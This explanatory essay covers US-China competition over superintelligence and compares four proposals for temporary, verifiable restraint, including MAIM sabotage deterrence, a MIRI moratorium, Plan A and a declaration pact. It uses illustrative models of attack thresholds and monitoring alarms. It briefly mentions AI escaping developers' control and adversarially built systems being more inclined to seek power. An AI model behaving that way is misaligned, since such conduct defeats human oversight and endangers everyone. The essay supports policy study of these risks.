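# Temporary and verifiable arrangements between great powers competing over advanced AI

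## What the powers are competing over and what has been proposed

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many AI companies say they intend to. Most frontier work happens in the United States and China, and strategists in both countries see the development of superintelligence as a question of national power. The two rivals might threaten or sabotage each other, or they might agree to slow down. An agreement is hard to design because neither side trusts the other and neither would promise to hold back forever. Since early 2025, several groups have tried to design one that would last only as long as necessary and that each side could verify.

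The rivalry already shows in official documents. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that AGI is a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. Defence planners in each country have to judge the other from this kind of evidence, although neither document proves that a government has committed itself to a race. The commission only advises, and Johnson infers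 intentions from plans and institutions.

### Why a lead might last

States want advanced AI partly for economic reasons. AI agents can work around the clock, so a country with more chips to run them has, in effect, more skilled workers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect chips to take over some of the role that population once played in national strength. They also describe two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could, for example, wreck a rival's infrastructure with a sudden cyberattack, but the rival would keep its nuclear deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", the deterrent would fail too, perhaps because AI had located the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or made a missile shield work. These weapons are hypothetical, but the argument requires only one of them to be possible, since a superintelligence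 could speed up the search for all of them at once.

AI also differs from earlier military technologies because it can work on improving itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. Such rapid progress, driven by AI systems doing AI research, is called an intelligence explosion.

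A small lead in AI could become a large one if the leader automates its research first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at around six months. Suppose automation makes the leader's research ten times as fast, a figure used only for illustration. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader will have made five years' worth of ordinary progress, assuming the follower steals nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues think such an advantage might persist for years or indefinitely.

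They also think that anyone who ran this process at full speed with existing safeguards would probably lose control of it. A rival therefore has reason to fear both that the project might succeed and that its developers might lose control. The risk of losing control also gives the leader a reason to hesitate, though perhaps not a sufficient one if its officials believe that coming second would be just as bad.

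Who wants a deal also depends on whether a lead would last, as Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026). If leads are short-lived, each side gains from knowing what the other is doing. But if a large enough lead is decisive, the side that is behind will welcome monitoring, while the side that is ahead has little reason to accept it.

### Why the chips are the thing to watch

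Training creates or changes an AI model by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer or a piece of software. Both use compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply, mostly in large data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Engineers usually measure hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second.

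People can copy or memorise algorithms and data, but chips are physical objects, and few firms can make the advanced ones. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, lists the main firms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026): companies such as Nvidia and Huawei design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China manufacture them. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a whole power plant supplies. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's main authors, said that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. Plan A depends on that figure being roughly right.

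Models built with more compute also tend to be more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. They compare chips to enriched uranium, a scarce input that states came to control as a way of regulating nuclear weapons.

A limit on chips can enforce a limit on training. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran nonstop at their full rated speed, and in practice chips run well below that speed. Anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model quickly would therefore need far more hardware than the limit allows, and inspectors could look for that hardware.

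Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP will yield in a little over four years what 10²⁴ yields today. Daley adds a second problem: reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computation at inference, with no new training run to detect. He still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

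### What "temporary" and "verifiable" would mean

An arrangement is temporary if it has an end date or an end condition. A date is easy to set, but it may arrive before anyone has solved the problem that prompted the pause. A condition avoids that risk, but the parties may later disagree about whether they have met it. None of the four proposals below has a fixed expiry date.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists kinds of claims that might need verifying, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the amount of compute in use. Verification cannot rule out all cheating and does not need to. The main concern is breakout, when a party leaves or breaks the agreement to race to a more powerful AI. Daley's standard is to make "consequential cheating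 detectable early enough to answer". A system fails that standard if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, even if its report is accurate.

Governments then have to make a political decision about how much doubt to tolerate. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical measurement. The treaty that the powers signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

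The technical outlook for verifying AI agreements is fairly hopeful, at least for work in known data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on such work within a few years if they made a serious effort. One route would be to install purpose-built monitoring hardware and set up a shared data centre that both sides trust to run confidential checks, though someone still has to build and install this equipment.

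### Four proposals

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that it already exists because rivals can sabotage any power's bid for AI dominance through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. The aim is to keep any state from gaining a strategic monopoly without waiting for a treaty, so MAIM sets no numerical limit and each power judges for itself which of its rival's projects are "destabilizing". A state could use inspections to show that a data centre is harmless and so spare it from attack. Hendrycks and his colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give way to détente, and then to a slow intelligence recursion (their term for fully autonomous AI research)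 supervised by several powers that have agreed how to share the benefits.

The same paper rejects a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and that each side would carry on in secret. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is a moratorium with elaborate provisions against secret development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards human extinction as a likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. They aim to prevent its creation until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and bans research that leads towards superintelligence. The 10²⁴ ceiling is about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released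 in January 2025. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and strong controls on misuse.

Plan A would allow much more AI development. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* was read by Vice President JD Vance, published the plan in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story that it offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that gives society time to prepare. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Companies would keep training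 new models below a capability ceiling, an agreed limit on how capable any party's AI may be, which the two governments would raise together. In the story, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the pause can run longer if alignment remains unsolved. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of its supplements, treats a MIRI-style halt as an alternative under the heading "Shut it all down", and the story includes such a halt for about six months in 2029.

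Daley's proposal, from August 2026, is the lightest of the four. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. Failing to declare such a run would be a breach, but the pact would not cap the size of declared runs, because its only aim is to prevent unwelcome surprises. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips and ask for access when it found discrepancies. Daley offers the pact as a test case for thinking about verification, not as a treaty ready to sign. He assumes, without arguing the point, that both governments want the advance warning. He gives no end date, but expects that the parties would have to change what they monitor as the technology changed.

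The restraint these schemes require ranges from almost none in Daley's pact to a near-complete stop in MIRI's. The schemes differ much less in what each side must learn about the other's chips.

| Proposal | What it limits | What the parties check | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Bids for AI dominance, as rivals judge them | Rival AI projects, by espionage and inspection | Détente, then slow development of superintelligence under joint supervision |
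| MIRI draft agreement | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Where chips are, what they are doing, and what researchers work on | When safety conditions hold, possibly after decades |
| Plan A | The capability of every party's AI, under a shared ceiling that rises | Chip supply, and activity inside audited data centres | With superintelligence in 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |
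| Daley's warning pact | Undeclared large training runs only | Declarations, against chip inventories and usage records | No end date; the parties revise what they monitor |

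## How the threat of sabotage is meant to deter a bid for superintelligence

MAIM is based on a rival's fear of a project that is racing towards superintelligence. The project endangers the rival whether its developers keep control of the AI or lose it, so Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the rival has reason to stop the project without waiting to find out which will happen.

They think the rival also has the means. They describe measures that escalate from espionage to covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They call an attack on a rival's AI project "maiming", and the owner could do little to prevent one. No state can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred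 billion dollars, and a rival could interfere during construction.

If the leading state expects a rival to wreck its project before completion, it gains little by starting, so it holds back and the rival doesn't have to attack. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because the threat is that the attempt will fail. The most severe steps on the escalation ladder are closer to deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the attempt succeeded.

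Hendrycks and his co-authors think states would have to work to maintain the balance. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. AI powers would likewise agree not to fortify their data centres. Each would need to see enough of the others' work, through spying and perhaps inspection, to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Each would also need cyber capabilities good enough that it rarely had to consider a missile strike. They would explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that no one mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, and keep large stocks of chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, whom threats might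 not deter.

### Prediction and recommendation

The argument for MAIM is part description and part advice. The claims that states have a motive for sabotage and that data centres are easy targets are descriptive, and they appear under the heading "MAIM Is the Default Regime". The agreed ladder, the remote sites and the promise not to fortify are recommendations to governments. Accounts also differ on whether MAIM already exists. The paper's abstract says AI powers are already in it, while the executive summary says they are "already approaching" it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay for general readers, says MAIM will "become the default regime" as nations recognise the possibility. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that they could not tell whether MAIM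 was meant as description or advice. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath their essay, granted that this "could have been clearer".

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later separated the two claims and estimated the probability of the descriptive one. Assuming the United States leads, he gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack hard enough to delay the American effort by at least six months. If it did attack, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step toward it looks likely.

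Whether governments should want such a standoff is a separate question from how likely it is. A reader could accept Delaney's 25% estimate and still think the standoff worth promoting. Delaney thinks its desirability depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help alignment research, and how one values a future that America shares with China.

So far there has been little public sign of threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, asked in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) why nobody could point to any, apart from export controls. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, finds that neither government behaves as if a moment of decisive disadvantage were close. The main reply to the critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks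 and Khoja, September 2025), points out that intelligence and cyber agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. If so, the preparations could be well advanced without outsiders knowing. But the original paper says deterrence requires each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, and secret preparations do not meet that requirement.

### When an attack would look worthwhile

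A simple inequality, purely illustrative, helps to show what the critics and defenders disagree about. Let q be a state's belief, between 0 and 1, that its rival is near a decisive lead. Let s be the chance that sabotage works, L the state's loss if the rival succeeds, and C the cost of the attack, including retaliation. The state attacks when

q × s × L > C

The left side is the loss that the state expects its attack to prevent. With L = 100, s = 0.5 and C = 20, in arbitrary units, the condition becomes 50q > 20, so the state acts once q passes 0.4. Changing s or C moves that threshold substantially.

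| Situation | s | C | The state attacks once q passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Cheap, deniable sabotage | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Heavy retaliation likely | 0.5 | 45 | 0.9 |
| Partly protected data centres | 0.25 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Well-protected data centres | 0.2 | 20 | 1, so it never attacks |

Suppose a state attacks when it sees a 0.4 probability that a rival's project is near a decisive lead. If its judgement is well calibrated, about six in ten such attacks would hit a project that was not near one. The attacks would still look rational to the state because L is so large.

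The racing state makes a different calculation. Suppose that it also values success at 100, that its project costs 30 and would succeed if left alone, and that it is certain a rival will attack. If s is 0.5, the project still has an even chance of success. That chance is worth 50, which is more than the project costs, so the state goes ahead. A value of s at which a rival would choose sabotage can therefore be too low to deter the state from racing.

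### Striking first instead of striking back

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side keeps enough weapons safe from a first strike to destroy the attacker afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model of the AGI race, shows why that worked. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, I the cost of mounting the attack, and V the value of winning. An attacker breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so striking pays only if V is greater than

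V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 50% chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 102. If the chance falls to 5%, victory has to be worth more than 1,920. A first strike is therefore less attractive when retaliatory forces are harder to destroy, and also when war would be more destructive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an AGI race with no equivalent of a nuclear second strike. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it dominates the loser in every domain, so the loser cannot retaliate. If the winner's AI escapes control, the loser is ruined along with everyone else, even if it stayed out of the race. The prospect of catastrophe therefore deters either side much less than it does between nuclear powers.

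MAIM tries to fill the gap by having states attack a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that it relies on pre-emption, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics have relied too much on the nuclear comparison. Wildeford and Delaney had listed features of MAD that MAIM lacks, including knowing who attacked and being sure that one's own forces will survive to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government can fear losing its project without knowing who would destroy it, and that MAIM doesn't require retaliation.

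That reply handles the problem of attribution fairly well, but it leaves MAIM more open to another objection. Mazarr argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could profit by attacking first, whereas MAIM makes readiness to attack first a permanent policy. A government practising MAIM has to act on a forecast of what someone else's research will produce, while a nuclear power can wait to respond until missiles appear on its radar.

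### Judging a rival's progress from outside

That forecast is q in the inequality, and a state has to make it by watching a secretive rival. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States or China could watch well enough. Chips and data centres, the obvious things to track, can mislead. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors, surprised senior officials from two administrations. A breakthrough might also happen faster than intelligence agencies can report it, and in the United States alone there are at least a dozen frontier laboratories to watch, some with several sites. Spying can also do harm, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its work too.

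Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States might then sabotage a harmless project. American agencies could also make the opposite error and miss a powerful new architecture, allowing China to reach superintelligence unopposed. Each government knows that the other faces the same uncertainty, so both have a reason to strike early.

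Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They say the danger comes from the race itself, and that MAIM's escalation ladders, talks and transparency measures would reduce it. They have a point, because rivals who cannot see each other's work are in danger under any doctrine. But when both have sabotage plans ready and have announced that they will use them, a misreading can lead to war in fewer steps, so the threat without the transparency could easily be worse than having neither.

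A state monitoring its rival also has to know what to look for. Hendrycks and Khoja say that fully autonomous AI research, or intelligence recursion, would clearly justify disruption. Abecassis thinks this line comes far too late, because an AI that can develop ordinary software by itself is already close to one that can do AI research. A rival would therefore have very little time to act between acceptable use and a decisive lead. A government could also approach the line gradually, handing over a little more of the research each month without ever giving its rival an obvious occasion to act, which strategists call salami slicing. This scenario has become less hypothetical since Abecassis wrote. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, given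 how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that a line does not have to be precise to deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Governments could clarify their lines through regular talks, and if the talks failed, a government could use a minor act of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because everybody would recognise a national blackout, whereas a state that automates its research bit by bit may sincerely believe that it has not crossed any line.

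Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier lines with wider margins, provided there is enough transparency to enforce them. The two camps largely agree here, because once both powers have accepted a limit on chips and opened up enough to check it, they have most of an agreement.

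It is less clear how states would get as far as inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give a state leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need inspections already in place to detect the breaches it threatens to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with ordinary espionage and develop into verification, and they describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. Espionage may solve the problem for now, but only while the laboratories stay easy to penetrate.

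### How much sabotage could stop

Good intelligence is of little use if the attack fails, and estimates of s vary as much as estimates of q. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the industry is exposed both through its data centres and through its hardware supply chain, which powerful states could block for months or years.

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects but not stop them. Developers who discover interference can resume from an earlier version of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis watched, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. He saw development slow on both sides but never stop, though he admits that the sample is limited. Wildeford and Delaney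 add that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier raised a related problem about incentives. A state that gives up its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose in a successful attack, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid one. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that carries on. That state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It would see that some methods, above all a recursion, were more likely to bring an attack, and it might choose slower ones. If it kept fortifying and refused to talk, other governments would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks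 and Khoja doubt that any state would carry on under these pressures.

This is a reasonable case that sabotage could slow a project, but slowing a project falls well short of an assured malfunction. A delay is valuable if someone uses it to improve safeguards or negotiate. Otherwise, the rival faces the same loss a year later and must decide again whether to attack a target that is by then better protected.

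### The danger of a wider war

A state that expects sabotage to work must still consider how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The United States could therefore answer a threat of sabotage with a threat of its own, and China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the lack of a clear policy for deterring theft and sabotage of American AI a significant gap, and recommends that the United States commit to specific responses such as sanctions. Each commitment would raise C for a would-be saboteur, but MAIM depends on C staying low enough for the threat of sabotage to be believable.

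Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would readily go to war over a bid for superintelligence. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear state attacking another over an activity that looks harmless is hard to imagine. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Attitudes could also change quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression, so sabotaging it would be a form of self-defence.

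Some of MAIM's safeguards could also make an attack more likely. Remote data centres would keep civilians out of the line of fire, but a state would then attack on much weaker evidence. In the illustrative model, if moving the sites halves C from 20 to 10, the state attacks at a q of 0.2 instead of 0.4. RAND's early critique warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other with near paranoia.

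The escalation ladder is supposed to prevent this by increasing pressure in steps, with time to negotiate between them, but some of those steps may stop being available. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect frontier projects to become much harder to penetrate as governments take an interest in them and AI systems find and fix flaws in their software. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, a state that wants to keep up the threat has only missiles left. It might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there.

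Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. They are equally unsure how deterrence would affect alignment. A standoff could give researchers more time, but it would also encourage each government to build AI that is good at prevailing over a powerful adversary, and systems built for that purpose may be more inclined to seek power. They still think deterrence deserves study, particularly if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive lead was imminent.

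Two strategies from RAND would do roughly the opposite of what MAIM recommends. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while each disperses and protects its own systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also aim to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress. In the model both plans lower s, and when s is 0.2 an attack is never worthwhile. But nothing then restrains the race. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. If a small lead can suddenly become decisive, resilience still protects data centres from sabotage, but it does not reduce the fear that motivates the sabotage.

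### How long a bare standoff could last

Hendrycks and Khoja propose relying on MAIM only "for some years", until states can move to something they can verify. It probably could not hold much longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that threats against a few giant clusters will not stop improvements in algorithms and hardware, because those improvements do not depend on the clusters. Training is also becoming easier to spread across many sites. Eventually a state could push past today's frontier without any large data centre for a rival to find or hit. Both q and s would then be harder to estimate, and s would probably be lower.

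The threat of sabotage might lead to an attack rather than fade peacefully, because a government that can disable its rival's project this year, but doubts that it will be able to next year, has a reason to act now. Fortifying a project would give the rival the same reason to act early, which is why *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, calls for an understanding against it. But neither side can be sure that the other is honouring that understanding without some way to check.

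Delaney similarly thinks that even if the standoff forms, its survival for years or decades depends crucially on verification, because a state that cannot confirm its rival's restraint will feel pressure to break out first in secret. The best case for a standoff without verification is therefore that it could be a temporary step towards a verified agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and mutual vulnerability might supply one. The standoff would last only while frontier AI still needed large, exposed data centres, and the two sides would have to negotiate while each was prepared to attack the other's.

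## How openness can calm a standoff, and what it gives away

Two powers prepared to sabotage each other have a practical reason to let inspectors into some of their data centres. Inspectors could correct a misreading like the one Arnold imagines, in which American analysts mistake a Chinese cloud service for a bid for superintelligence. If a suspicious cluster of chips is training a dangerous model, inspectors may find out months before spies would, while a protest or a sanction could still stop the project.

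Inspections also help a government that is keeping its word, because without them other governments can't tell its assurances from those of a government that is cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, lists this benefit as one of three purposes of verification, along with catching and deterring violations.

### Openness with and without threats

For MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. Similar openness about data centres would make blanket sabotage less likely. They also mention joint off-switches, which would let several powers disable a project together.

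Their most ambitious suggestion, which they call speculative, is an AI inspector. It would run inside the data centre, read the code and commands, and report only whether the facility was creating a destabilising model. A human inspector would inevitably learn other things and might pass them on.

But the host would have to trust that this inspector was not leaking secrets, and the rival would have to trust that the host had not tampered with it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an analysis of new technology in arms control, argues that states need "demonstrable control" over monitoring, meaning proof of what a tool can collect and what it has collected. That proof is hard to provide for an AI model whose developers cannot fully explain its behaviour.

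Mazarr wants openness without the threat of attack. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States turn its promise not to attack into formal doctrine and be open about its own posture. The United States and China could begin with dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not remove the mistrust, so he would also have the United States gather as much intelligence as possible on Chinese AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience across society, including stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice at running essential services after an attack.

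But his plan to hide and disperse AI systems works against this openness. A rival cannot check hidden systems, so it could still fear that the other side was secretly pulling ahead.

### What an alarm should change

Openness calms a rival only if the evidence it produces is good enough. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is secretly racing for a decisive lead. The government's monitor catches 90% of such cheating but raises a false alarm about 10% of honest rivals. Out of 1,000 such cases, the rival is cheating in 50, and the monitor catches 45 of them. It also raises an alarm in 95 of the 950 honest cases. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are genuine, so after an alarm the government should put the chance of cheating at about 32%.

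In general, if p is the prior probability of cheating, d the share of cheating that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

P(cheating after an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Reducing false alarms to 1% makes a large difference:

| False-alarm rate | Alarms in 1,000 cases | Chance of cheating after an alarm | Chance of cheating after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 32% | 0.6% |
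| 1% | About 55 | 83% | 0.5% |

In the starting case of the earlier sabotage model, an attack was worthwhile once the government put the probability that its rival was cheating above 0.4. An alarm from the noisier monitor leaves that estimate below 0.4, so the government should investigate further. An alarm from the better monitor raises it well above 0.4. Better monitoring produces fewer alarms, but each one is more likely to lead to an attack, and about one in six of those attacks would still hit an honest rival.

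The result also depends heavily on the government's initial suspicion. If its prior is 7% instead of 5%, a single alarm from the noisier monitor is enough to raise its estimate above 0.4. But a government that starts at 50%, and would attack if it had no monitor, drops to 10% when the same monitor finds nothing. Reassurance and avoiding false alarms both matter most between rivals who already distrust each other.

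False alarms also accumulate. If the monitor runs every month and its errors are independent, an honest rival has a 72% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year with a 10% false-alarm rate, and an 11% chance with a 1% rate. The two sides therefore need a way to check an alarm before anyone acts on it. A second, independent check with the noisier monitor's error rates would raise the 32% probability of cheating to 81% if it also sounded an alarm, or return it to 5% if it didn't. For this reason, Daley wants any agreement to include a rapid challenge process.

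### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

Inspections can lower the 0.4 threshold. Inspectors may learn how a data centre's cooling works or which power lines it depends on, which could help a saboteur. If this knowledge raises the chance of successful sabotage from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.25. A single alarm from the noisier monitor would then make an attack look worthwhile.

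Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another watches it. Inspections must reveal enough to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the second would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so no deal is possible.

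A simplified form of their first condition, which ignores the discounting of future benefits, shows how much detection a deal needs. The state that could cheat will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can gain from the deal, which it would lose if caught, G is its gain from successful cheating, and k is the cost of trying. The left side covers both ways cheating can be discovered, through monitoring or through its own success, since the model assumes that everyone notices a success.

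With illustrative values of S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts if the secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period. If that chance is 20%, monitoring has to catch 87.5%. An AI project that could achieve a decisive lead quickly would therefore need much closer inspection than a slow one.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections gave away nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors could look everywhere. But their model has no false alarms, so it leaves out the danger that an honest state gets punished by mistake.

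Historical cases show that governments sometimes refuse inspections for reasons other than cheating. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections because they might reveal its military weaknesses. The great powers still agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by its own means.

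The trade-off is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a site. Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. A large data centre is as conspicuous as a silo, but like a fermenter it can be used for many things, including commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

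The same problem affects Daley's warning pact, which is meant to spare both sides a panicked, expensive effort to catch up. To confirm that a training run stayed below the declaration threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are being used to train. The answers could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

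Even limited reports can leak information over time. A series of compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, or store it until it had better AI to analyse it. Improving the tools that detect forbidden training runs also makes them better at finding these secrets.

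The Oxford report adds, however, that an inspection does not weaken security if spies already know everything it would reveal. If AI laboratories are as easy to penetrate as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, governments may have fewer secrets left to protect than they think. That would make an early agreement easier than one negotiated after laboratories improve their defences.

### Three inspections or seven

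Governments also have to agree on how much checking is enough. That argument can last for years, as it did in the test-ban talks that ended in 1963.

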